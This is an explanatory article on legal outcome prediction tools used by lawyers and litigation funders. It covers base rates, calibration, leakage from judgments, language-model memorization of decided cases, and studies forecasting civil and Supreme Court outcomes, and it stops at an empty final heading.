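# Legal outcome prediction tools and the risk of overreliance by lawyers and litigation funders

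## What legal outcome prediction tools do and who uses them

Legal outcome prediction tools are programs that estimate the outcome of a lawsuit, claim or motion, often as a probability. Lawyers use them when advising clients, insurers when setting aside money for claims, and litigation funders when choosing investments. A litigation funder pays the costs of someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of any recovery.

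Suppose a small manufacturer believes that a customer broke a supply contract and owes it $4 million. It cannot afford to sue, so it asks a funder to pay for the case. An analyst at the funder enters the details into a prediction tool, which gives a 70% chance of a win. This funding is typically non-recourse, which means the funder earns a return only if the case resolves successfully, as Perla (2024) explains in *The current (and future) state of AI in legal finance*. So the analyst needs to know what counts as a win in the tool's prediction, and how often plaintiffs won the cases it put at 70%.

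A civil case can end in several ways. Early on, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw the case out, usually because the plaintiff would have no right to relief even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. Later, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. A case that survives both can go to trial and end in a judgment. The parties can also settle at any point, usually on terms they keep private.

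Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sorted 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states by how they ended. Plaintiffs won a judgment in 22% of them. Another 44% ended in a judgment for the defendant or a final dismissal, which the study counts as a loss, and 34% ended in a settlement that appeared in the record. Other estimates of the settlement rate are much higher. An older study of two federal districts, which Lera and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of cases settled, and Perla puts the rate at about 90% for commercial disputes. Part of the gap exists because these figures cover different sets of disputes. Another part may exist because a case that the parties settle privately and then drop can look like a plain dismissal on the docket.

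If the 70% for the contract claim is the chance of a judgment for the plaintiff, with settlement as a separate possibility, then part of the remaining 30% is the chance of a settlement that would also pay the funder. If the tool's makers used only cases that went to judgment, the 70% is the plaintiff's chance of winning if the case doesn't settle, and a commercial dispute is fairly likely to settle.

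The funder isn't the only one who needs a forecast. The manufacturer had to make one before deciding to sue. The customer will make one when it considers a settlement offer, and its insurer will make one when it sets a reserve, the sum it holds back to cover the claim. People have long made these forecasts informally, and Lera and colleagues point to earlier research in which litigants and their lawyers were overconfident about their own cases. A tool can therefore improve on informal forecasts without being very good.

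### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tools provide statistics on judges and courts. A lawyer enters a judge, a type of case and a type of motion, and sees how often the judge has ruled each way. LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) gives the example of a judge who decides summary judgment motions for plaintiffs 70% of the time in intellectual property cases. A lawyer who uses that past rate as a prediction assumes that the new motion is like the old ones. Lex Machina, an analytics service owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, sells this kind of data. Nathaniel Haas, a litigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawyers Embrace Litigation Analytics but Still Rely on Human Judgment* (2026), warned that such a rate may have little value if it is based on only a handful of cases or on dissimilar ones.

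Other tools are models trained on the records of past cases. The one that Lera and colleagues built shows the steps well, because they published them:

1. A language model reads each filing and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as the area of law, the relief sought and the status of pending motions.
2. Software converts the text of the record so far into a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that similar disputes get similar lists.
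3. The system finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that courts had already resolved, and records how often plaintiffs won them.
4. It adds the experience and win rates of the judge and the law firms in similar earlier cases.

The model uses 98 such features to compute the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, and recomputes them at every filing. Comparison with similar earlier cases was the strongest predictor, and experienced litigators would say they predict outcomes in much the same way.

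Pre/Dicta sells predictions of how US federal judges will rule. According to LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025), its models draw on 15 million past federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each. These include the judge's education, politics and net worth, and the size and industry of the parties. A user only has to enter a case number or caption, and Pre/Dicta (2023) described its method as independent of the facts of the case and of legal precedent. If the analyst used this tool on the manufacturer's claim, the wording of the contract would not affect the estimate.

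Some trained models predict how much money a case might bring, but not whether it will succeed. Predict.Law, a tool for personal injury lawyers, takes in medical records and other case papers and returns a likely award. Stanford CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026) records a demonstration in which the company's chief executive, Pat Wilburn, entered a made-up client injured in Miami by a driver working for Walmart. The tool returned $133,000. Asked about cases that fail, Wilburn said that the current versions do not predict liability. The $133,000 is therefore what the claim might bring if it succeeds, while its value today also depends on how likely it is to succeed. Confusing the two is a practical risk in lending, since Wilburn also mentioned a lawyer who had sent one of the tool's reports to a litigation lender to support a loan.

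The newest method is to give the case papers to a general language model, or to a legal product built on one, and ask it to predict the outcome. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a small test in which three products (CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé) were given the same materials after oral argument in a pending criminal case about a warrant for phone location data. Each was asked to simulate the Supreme Court's decision. These tools return a written prediction with reasons, and a percentage if the user asks for one. The percentage need not be based on a count of past cases. It may still be a good estimate, but the only way to find out is to compare many such percentages with actual outcomes.

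### Base rate, accuracy and calibration

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of cases, before anyone looks at the particular case. Legalist, a California funder, has seen 248 investments through to the end across its four litigation funds, and two thirds of them were wins, according to Bloomberg Government's *Legalist Closes $415 Million Legal Fund, Stays ‘True to Mission’* (2026). For a funder with that record, a tool that puts a typical new case at 70% has added about three percentage points to what the funder could have said with the file still closed. Against the 22% of cases that plaintiffs won in the sample of Lera and colleagues, 70% would be a striking forecast. (The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Legalist chose its cases carefully, and its wins presumably include settlements that paid.)

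Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and it means little without the base rate. Pre/Dicta's *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?*, the company's launch announcement, names two California judges who each deny 55% of motions to dismiss in securities cases. Someone who always predicts "denied" before these judges will be right about 55% of the time without any software. Similarly, a forecaster who predicted a loss for the plaintiff in every case in the 12-state sample would be right 44% of the time, while the trained model was right in 61% of its forecasts.

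A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the funder collects 50 past cases that the tool gave a 70% chance of winning, about 35 of them should be wins. If only 25 are, the tool is too optimistic at that level, and the analyst should treat its 70% as roughly 50%. Good calibration isn't enough, because a tool that gave every Legalist case a 67% chance would be well calibrated on that portfolio but wouldn't help the funder choose between two claims.

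*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) measured the calibration of two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was about 16 percentage points. With a gap of that size, a reported 70% would mean a true figure near 54% or 86%, and a funder might well decline a case at 54% but accept it at 86%. Feeding the models' estimates through a pipeline of statistical formulas meant to improve them widened the gap to about 46 points. The court had already decided these human rights cases, so the results don't apply directly to a pending contract claim.

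### What lawyers use the tools for

Most of the evidence on use comes from surveys about legal analytics, a term that covers tables of a judge's past rulings as well as forecasts. Lex Machina's 2026 survey covered 207 people at US law firms. LexisNexis reports that 86% of respondents at firms with more than 50 lawyers had used legal analytics in their litigation practice, against 44% at smaller firms. In the company's first survey, in 2018, the overall figure was 38%, according to the Los Angeles Times. All respondents to the 2026 survey agreed that analytics add value to their practice, even though more than half of those at smaller firms had not reported using any, which suggests that the answers reflect goodwill as much as experience. The survey also comes from a company that sells legal analytics.

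Respondents said they used the data to assess exposure, evaluate judges and opposing counsel, and strengthen motions. The most common business use, at firms of every size, was pitching to clients, which lawyers can do without relying on a forecast.

In the first quarter of 2026, Law.com Compass, a research service for law firms, asked AI and innovation leaders at 300 US firms whether AI can accurately predict the results of legal cases. Of these, 62% said yes, with some limitations, 17% said the tools are not accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. Bardash reports in *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts* (Legaltech News, June 1, 2026) that lawyers mostly use the predictions to corroborate their own thinking about strategy or to look for holes in it. A lawyer looking for holes can benefit even from a mediocre tool, but one who wants corroboration may stop thinking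 as soon as the tool agrees. The survey collected opinions from people whose job is to bring AI into their firms and did not measure the tools' accuracy.

Pre/Dicta's managers told LawNext that insurers use their product to assess claims early, and that mediators use it to move both sides of a negotiation toward realistic positions. *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' firms use AI to identify the cases most likely to bring a large jury award.

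### Finding cases and deciding on them

Much of what is called prediction among litigation funders is a search for cases. Legalist's algorithm, which the company calls the "truffle sniffer", scans court dockets for promising lawsuits by court, judge and type of case. The company then contacts the plaintiff's lawyers. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024), Legalist's chief executive, Eva Shang, said that people, not the software, did the underwriting, which means judging what a case is worth and whether to back it. Qanlex, which funds cases in Latin America and Europe, likewise said that its program ranks cases and writes to potential clients, and that its staff investigate before it provides any money.

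When a search algorithm wrongly selects a file, the mistake does little harm as long as someone reads the file afterwards. But nobody reads the files the algorithm passes over, so nobody catches the relevant ones it missed.

The division may be getting less clear. Bloomberg Government reported that by April 2026 Legalist was also using data from its finished cases to better assess outcomes and underwriting, although a match from the algorithm still began a conversation with staff. Mustang Litigation Funding has gone further toward using predictions to decide which cases to fund. It chose a predictive engine from Theo Ai to automate its case review. The announcement, *Mustang Litigation Funding Selects Theo Ai to Transform Case Underwriting* (Moran), promises faster selection and "a greater rate of success". The two companies made that promise at the start of their partnership.

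Apex Litigation Finance, a British funder, uses prediction more modestly than its website suggested. The website advertised the ability to predict outcomes, timelines and settlement amounts, but its chief executive, Maurice Power, told Bloomberg Government in 2024 that the available data was quite poor and the ability to predict limited. CourtQuant, the start-up whose model Apex had first explored, had shut down, and Apex had hired people to build something similar. Power said that the company commits no capital without its own team's assessment and uses the model mostly to spot cases it does not want, which is a sensible use of a weak predictor.

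Therium, another large funder, agreed with Solomonic, a London analytics company, to use its data on past cases. Therium's chief investment officer, Neil Purslow, told the Law Gazette that the data would "underpin our investment decisions". The announcement of the agreement included no figures on how accurate anyone's forecasts had been.

Pre/Dicta says it predicts the outcome of motions to dismiss with 85% accuracy across all 94 federal district courts. A defendant who loses such a motion has not lost the case, which continues. When the company added summary judgment, class certification and other motions in 2023, it modeled likely outcomes from data profiles instead of predicting them as it did for motions to dismiss, according to LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023). Our analyst therefore can't use the 85% figure to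 estimate the manufacturer's chance of being paid. Without the base rate for motions of that kind, the figure is not much help in assessing the motion to dismiss either.

Independent tests are beginning to appear. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four general language models from 2025 predict every argued case of the Supreme Court's 2025 term, and concluded that the usual performance measures made the models look better than they were. Funders can also run tests on their own files. Burford Capital, one of the largest funders, has tried AI on its closed cases to see whether the technology could predict their outcomes. David Perla, then its co-chief operating officer, told Bloomberg Government in 2024 that no one had a push-button tool that was dramatically better, and that "you still have to read the case". Closed cases are convenient for testing because their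 outcomes are known, but they carry a risk called leakage, which means that the file may contain traces of the outcome that nobody would have had while the case was open.

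## Forecasting a pending case and classifying a decided one

A funder looking at the manufacturer's contract claim has the complaint, the contract, some letters and the client's account. A researcher building a prediction model usually has none of these, because courts publish judgments much more readily than case files. So the researcher takes old judgments, cuts out the rulings, and trains a model to identify who won from the remaining text.

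Both tasks usually go by the name of prediction. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, proposed separate names for them. Forecasting means predicting an outcome from information that existed before anyone knew the outcome. Outcome classification means assigning an outcome to a case from text that someone wrote after the court had decided it. (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, split classification further, but the line that matters to a funder is the one between forecasting and everything else.)

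Researchers normally test a model on cases held back from training, to guard against a model that has merely memorized its training cases. This is still classification rather than forecasting, because whoever wrote up the held-back cases also knew how they ended.

### One dispute before and after judgment

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from China. A landlord sued a restaurant tenant for 142,082 yuan. About 45,800 of that was unpaid rent and fees, 41,800 was discounts the landlord wanted back, and the rest was penalties. The landlord said the tenant still hadn't moved out on July 7, 2023. The tenant produced an application to close the restaurant that gave May 31 as the moving-out date, and supported that date with chat messages exchanged with one of the landlord's managers.

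The judge found that the tenant had not left before July 7 and owed rent for June, and awarded 35,752 yuan, a quarter of what the landlord had asked for. Anyone assessing the claim before the ruling knew that the landlord wanted a large sum and that the parties disputed when the tenant had left. A model trained on the judgment would be working from a text written after the judge had settled that date, which decided much of the case.

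Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why this happens generally. Each side revises its story to answer the other's. Witnesses depart from their earlier statements at the hearing, and the court has to choose between conflicting versions of the facts. The judge also leaves out anything irrelevant to the legal rules that turned out to matter. Suppose a judge rejects the manufacturer's claim because the manufacturer delivered late. The judgment will describe the deliveries in detail and may skip months of argument about price. A model can learn to associate long passages about deliveries with losing plaintiffs, but while the case is pending nobody knows whether the deliveries or the price will decide it.

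Liu and colleagues measured how much the judge's findings help language models predict outcomes. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases and asked the models whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. GPT-4o classified 55.8% of claims correctly when given the facts as the judge found them, and 50.7% when given only the claims and the two sides' evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. Always answering "fully supported" would have been right 38.7% of the time. Without the judge's findings, the models did slightly better when asked to guess those findings before predicting the outcome.

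The gap of five points probably understates the problem, since the researchers had to extract the lists of evidence from the judgments too. A funder's file also contains documents that a judge would not think worth mentioning. Clients get facts wrong as well. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models conduct legal consultations, pairs the client's understanding of the facts with the court's record in 461 cases, and has a separate label for cases where the record corrects, narrows or rejects the client's version.

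### The same cases from two sets of documents

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, allows a cleaner comparison. For roughly 15 to 20% of applications, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account, with questions to the government, often years before it rules. Medvedeva and colleagues matched these summaries to the eventual decisions, so they could train the same models on the same cases twice, once on the early summaries and once on the facts sections of the judgments. Both times, the task was to determine whether the court found any violation.

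They scored the models by F1, a measure that needs some explanation. For each possible answer, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that answer that were right, and recall is the share of the cases with that answer that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines how often a model's predictions of an outcome are right with the share of those outcomes it finds, and it is low if either number is low. Macro F1, the version used here, averages the F1 scores for each possible answer. H-BERT, a neural language model adapted to long documents, was tested on the early summaries of cases decided in 2019. Its predictions of a violation were right 72% of the time and it found 63% of the violations, for an F1 of 0.67. For "no violation" the figures were 57% and 67%, for an F1 of 0.61 and an average of 0.64. Working from the judgments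 in the same cases, H-BERT had a macro F1 of 0.92.

The researchers repeated the comparison for other years, each time training on earlier cases than those in the test:

| Year of decision | H-BERT, from judgments | H-BERT, from early summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The well-known scores of 0.92 and 0.64 come from the year with the widest gap. From 2016 to 2018 the gap was still large, at 0.16 to 0.18. The other two models in the study also did better from judgments in every year from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 the scores from judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in the length or vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the court's policies, but found nothing that explained the drop. This weakens the evidence somewhat, but it is hard to dismiss a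 result that held for all three models over four years.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to leakage. The early summaries contain only the applicant's side, while the facts in a judgment also reflect the government's answer. A lawyer in a pending case has often seen the other side's answer, so a forecaster could legitimately have some of the information the summaries lack. The researchers did rule out the greater length of judgments as an explanation. When they trimmed the judgments to the length of the summaries, the score of their simplest model, which weighs words and short phrases, hardly fell in any year and rose in 2019. That model also relied on longer phrases when it worked from judgments, about 2.5 words on average against 1.4, which is consistent with it picking up stock phrases from judicial writing.

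The models' accuracy was also modest in absolute terms. In 2019 the three models predicted 61% to 67% of cases correctly from the summaries, and the court found a violation in 58% of those cases. In 2020 they got 60% to 65% right, less than the 67% they would have got by answering "violation" every time.

Few studies have attempted even this. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used data suitable for prediction, and 7 of those worked from text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. The 12 reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Elsewhere, figures above 90% are common, including 99% for French courts and 98% for the human rights court. A lawyer who sees an accuracy above 90% in a sales presentation should ask which documents the model was given and when they were written.

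Leakage can also get in through data that look harmless. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim. A forecaster would have this value if it is the sum the plaintiff first demanded, but not if it is the sum established during the proceedings. Users of another system must answer questions about the case that only a judge can answer with authority, so they supply part of the decision before getting a prediction. A judge's win rate also leaks information if it includes rulings made after the case in question began. Lera and colleagues, whose model forecasts from court filings, drew win rates and similar cases only from lawsuits that had ended before the new one started. They also removed every document filed on or after the date of the final disposition.

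Medvedeva and McBride accept that a model may still be trained on judgments, and that the extra data may even help, as long as the model is tested only on information its users would have had before the decision.

### What 200 phrases can do

Most researchers can't get the earlier documents, so it would be useful to know how much leakage matters in a collection of judgments and whether it can be removed. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers.

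The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, because one judgment may decide several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the model received a description of a few words and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. Language models wrote both from the judgments, and the instructions for the summaries were designed to exclude the outcome. The model had to answer "win", "loss" or "other", where "other" covers results such as an order to submit more evidence. Human experts labeled the 1,128 claims in the test.

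The main model was simple. It looked for 5,000 three-word phrases and gave each a weight for or against each answer. Its macro F1 was 62.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Legal experts given the same descriptions and summaries scored about 51, so the model appeared to outperform them.

The researchers then had a language model go through the 5,000 phrases and flag any that plausibly gave away the result. It flagged 200, among them "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". With this list they ran three experiments:

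1. They trained a new model on the 200 phrases alone and deleted everything else. It scored 56.1. Always answering "loss" would score about 22, if the test claims were divided like the full set.
2. They kept the original model but deleted the 200 phrases from the test claims. Its score fell from 62.3 to 60.9.
3. They deleted the phrases before training and trained the model again. It scored 61.6.

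A model given almost no information about a dispute except a few telltale phrases can therefore achieve most of the full score and outperform the human experts. The annotators also marked about a quarter of the test claims as containing language that revealed the outcome, and nearly every standard model did better on those claims than on the rest, so leakage does inflate scores. But the retrained model lost less than a point, so it must have used other information. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers treat them as contaminated and audit them.

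That conclusion depends on the list of phrases, which is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. The language model's answers matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", had a strong weight toward a win, but it is also the ordinary name for a type of wage claim in British employment law, and a worker could write it on the claim form at the start of the case. If the list holds many phrases like that one, part of the 56.1 comes from information about the type of claim, which is legitimate to use. The list has presumably also missed some giveaways, which the retrained model could still use.

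No list of phrases to delete could change the fact that every input came from a judgment. Deleting "claimant failed to" doesn't restore the facts that the judge left out or reopen the questions that the judge settled. The 61.6 is a score for classifying decided cases from somewhat cleaner text. How the same model would do on claim forms is unknown, because researchers largely can't get them.

Cruder leakage is easy to find with a quick check. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) audited tests built from the court registries of five European countries. A keyword search alone could tell Dutch judgments from Dutch advisory opinions 96% of the time, because the documents are labeled as such near the top. When Ovcharov masked the labels, one language model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Those tasks tested identifying the type of document. When the task was to predict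 the outcomes of French cases from the facts section, with the ruling removed, the keyword search found no wording that gave away the outcome. Seven of the nine language models scored between 30% and 41% on that task, and always choosing the most common outcome would have scored 32%.

### Models that may have read the decision

With a general language model, the leak can come from the training data, a huge body of public text that may include the judgment, news reports about it and later decisions that cite it. A 2026 model asked to forecast a 2019 case may reproduce the known result instead of predicting it. Giving the model only the original complaint doesn't help, because the complaint may be enough to identify the case.

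Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date is only a partial remedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 forecasting-tournament questions on subjects such as politics, business and technology. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models did much better on questions whose answers had become known before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to ignore what they knew closed only 48% of this gap.

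To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all resolved in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. On questions resolved after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21, which suggests that its apparent skill on the 2024 questions was mostly memory.

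Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to check whether it used knowledge of later events. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning under the cutoff instruction, more than 98% of it contained no reference to later events, but the gap remained. Models trained specifically to reason made the fewest such references and had the largest gaps.

These were not court cases. The closest measurement for court cases is by Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They asked a model, Qwen3.5-35B, to estimate the petitioner's chance of winning in 100 US Supreme Court cases, and told it to use only what was public at a date between oral argument and decision. They then split its written reasoning into single statements and checked when each had become public. To measure how much each statement mattered, they reran the model with different subsets of the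 statements and recorded how the prediction changed. By this measure, 11.7% of the reasoning that drove the predictions used information from after the cutoff.

Removing it made almost no difference. The model's score (1 minus the Brier score) was 0.815 before the model reviewed its own reasoning and replaced the offending statements, and 0.813 afterward. Always predicting 50% would score 0.75. Zhang and colleagues infer that memory adds very little in legal prediction, because the model can get most of what it needs from precedent and the procedural record. They may be right, but their method can only detect memories that appear in the written reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that memories can also improve a model's performance without appearing there. The scores could therefore be nearly identical either because memory didn't matter or because it mattered and survived the cleaning.

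In some cases, a model's prediction can rest entirely on its knowledge of the outcome. Zhang and colleagues describe the appeal of Joyce Hargress, whom the US Social Security Administration had refused disability benefits. The model gave her a 0% chance of winning, and all five statements in its reasoning described the court's ruling against her. After the model replaced them with statements about how such appeals normally go, its estimate rose to 15%. Hargress lost, so the 0% estimate scores better, but only the 15% estimate is a forecast, because the other was based on the ruling itself.

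Other evidence on whether models memorize legal cases is thin. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that in early experiments models had memorized human rights cases, especially widely discussed ones. The study then switched to 30 recent cases, some of which were still older than the model's training cutoff. By contrast, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that models know much of US case law but hardly depend on that knowledge. Disguising the cases lowered the accuracy of models specialized in choosing between fixed answers by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. However, the task was to identify what a cited case had held, not to predict who would win. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) tested models on sorting decisions into topics and, despite its title, did not measure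 whether they remembered outcomes.

Memory is probably strongest for famous cases. In the tournament questions, the instruction to ignore later events closed 91% of the gap for business but only 33% for geopolitics, which gets far more coverage. A contract dispute between a small manufacturer and its customer may barely appear in a model's training data. If so, a test on old commercial cases would be less contaminated than a test on Supreme Court cases, but people outside the company that trained the model can't easily confirm this.

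The safest test uses cases decided after the model's training ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, set aside 90 such legal cases from after February 2026 to compare with 100 older ones. Medvedeva and McBride go further and recommend collecting the documents while cases are still pending, recording the predictions, and waiting for the courts to rule. In commercial lawsuits that can take years, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

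## How accurate forecasts of pending cases are

Researchers can test forecasts without waiting years for new judgments by reconstructing what the court file of a finished lawsuit contained while the case was pending. Lera and colleagues did this with their 102,721 civil cases, filed between 1996 and 2022. As far as they know, nobody had measured forecasts of ordinary civil litigation on this scale before. Most other tests concern the US Supreme Court, which decides fewer than 60 argued cases in a typical recent term and has little in common with a court that hears contract claims.

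### A forecast at every filing

The 12-state sample contains 835,190 filings and orders, and a case with ten documents has ten forecasts. The researchers treated the most probable of the three outcomes (a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement) as the model's prediction.

Suppose the manufacturer has just filed its complaint. If plaintiffs won six of the ten most similar earlier cases, the model receives 60% as an input, along with the win rates in larger groups of similar cases. It receives each win rate twice, once from comparing full texts and once from comparing short summaries. The five most influential inputs were all win rates of this kind. Information about judges and law firms added comparatively little, although part of their influence may already be reflected in the results of the similar cases. Later the model also receives any rulings on motions, which are legitimate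 inputs because the lawyers on both sides would know about them.

The model turns these inputs into probabilities using 500 rounds of small decision trees. Each tree applies up to three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether similar plaintiffs won more than half of their cases, and adjusts the running estimate to correct the errors of earlier trees.

Lera and colleagues split the cases chronologically, training a model on the 82,176 that began earliest and testing it on the 20,545 that began latest. A random split would have let the model learn from lawsuits filed after the ones it had to forecast, which is impossible in actual use.

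The model was 61% accurate, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test set. (This baseline differs from the 44% given earlier for always guessing a loss because that figure covers the full sample, counted by case, while this one covers the later cases, counted by document.) A simpler model given only basic facts, such as the court, the area of law, the types of party and the money claimed, was 58% accurate, so the text, similar cases, judges and law firms together added three percentage points.

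Some forecasts were much better than the average. When the model gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses above 90% it was right 95% of the time. It made such confident forecasts for about one document in twenty. Taking 96% as their average accuracy, the accuracy for everything else is:

(0.61 − 0.05 × 0.96) / 0.95 ≈ 0.59

The model was correct about 59% of the time for nineteen out of twenty documents. It was correct only about half the time when it gave the plaintiff a middling chance of winning.

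The model also predicted settlement often. It identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, and its settlement predictions were right 57% of the time, which implies that it predicted settlement for about two thirds of all documents. A settlement prediction is of limited help to a funder, because a $4 million claim can settle for $3 million or for less than the legal fees. The model predicted plaintiff wins less often. Those predictions were right 77% of the time, but it missed 60% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. A funder who backed only the predicted winners would have picked mostly winners but turned away most of the plaintiffs who went on to win.

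Lera and colleagues count a case as a loss for the plaintiff when the parties settle privately and the docket shows only a dismissal. A model that correctly predicted settlement in such a case was therefore marked wrong. This flaw in the scoring matters to funders in particular. Nobody knows in how many of the recorded losses the plaintiff was paid.

### Which cases were hardest

Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, which is calculated from the three probabilities:

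H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, and about 1.10 when it gives each of the three outcomes a third. Average entropy in the test ranged from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest. A typical forecast was therefore about as uncertain as one of 70%, 20% and 10%, which has an entropy of 0.80.

Torts (injury and similar claims) were by far the easiest cases to predict, contract disputes fell in the middle, and property, intellectual property and business disputes were the hardest. Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than cases with individuals or government bodies, and federal cases were harder than state ones.

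A commercial funder is therefore likely to see mostly the kinds of case that are harder to predict. The subject of the manufacturer's claim is of average difficulty, but having a company on each side makes the claim harder to predict, and it would be harder still in federal court. A funder of patent suits faces even harder cases. An accuracy somewhat below 59% seems a reasonable guess for a portfolio of such cases, though the comparison between types of case measured the model's uncertainty, not its accuracy.

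The near-certain forecasts probably come largely from cases that no funder would see, since a plaintiff hardly needs an investor when the defendant doesn't show up. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end in a judgment because the defendant never seriously contests them, and they point out that much state litigation consists of routine claims by companies against individuals without lawyers.

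More information helped least where the outcome was least clear. Lera and colleagues sorted the test documents into fifteen groups by uncertainty and compared the full model with the simpler one. In the most predictable group, the two models disagreed on 3% of documents, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least predictable group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the simpler model was right slightly more often.

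Forecasts also didn't become more certain as cases progressed. They were less certain for documents filed late in a case than for early ones, but only because most late documents come from long cases, which were hard to predict from the start. Among cases of the same eventual length, average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. A funder who waits a year for pleadings and motions to accumulate before deciding shouldn't expect this kind of model's forecasts to be much more certain.

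Some disputes may be hard to predict because the law leaves them open until a judge decides them, or because the facts that decide them are missing from the public record. Lera and colleagues can't tell which from their data. The second explanation is more hopeful for a funder, who can ask the client for emails, delivery records and an honest account of what went wrong. The model didn't use exhibits, and a contract is usually attached to a complaint as an exhibit, so the model must often have forecast contract cases using only the passages that the lawyers chose to quote. Lera and colleagues therefore describe the predictability they found as a lower bound. A lawyer with the whole file might still not do better than 59%, since lawyers also misjudge their own cases.

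### Forecasting the Supreme Court

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts the main attempts to forecast Supreme Court decisions. For the term that began in October 2002, Ruger and colleagues compared an algorithm that used six inputs with 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The algorithm predicted 75% of cases correctly. Individual experts were right 59% of the time, rising to 66% when the experts on each case voted. In 2017 Katz, Bommarito and Blackman published a model that predicted the court's decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only data from earlier terms for each prediction. It got about 70% of cases and 72% of individual justices' votes right.

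These figures look less impressive next to a very simple rule. The court chooses its own cases and tends to pick those in which it suspects that the lower court was wrong, so it reverses much more often than it affirms. Stiglitz ran the older models again on the term that began in October 2024, alongside a new model:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
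| Ruger and colleagues' algorithm | 72% | 68% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 75% | 68% |
| The same, using only what was known at oral argument | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 76% | 81% |

With the inputs available at oral argument, the 2017 model predicted winners exactly as well as someone who said "reverse" every time.

Stiglitz's model is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, further trained on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. It uses the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, including how often each justice questioned each side. It estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation combines the nine estimates into a probability of reversal for the case. The vote estimates were fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual rates of votes to reverse by about six percentage points on average.

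With fewer than 60 cases in the term, luck could account for a good part of the result. The lead over the FantasySCOTUS players is three or four cases. If the term is treated as a random sample, a score of 82% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 70% and 90%, which includes the 73% for always guessing "reverse". The outcomes could also have leaked into the extracts from the filings, because Stiglitz produced these with other, more advanced language models, some of which may have been trained on text that reported how the cases ended.

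### Crowds and newer models

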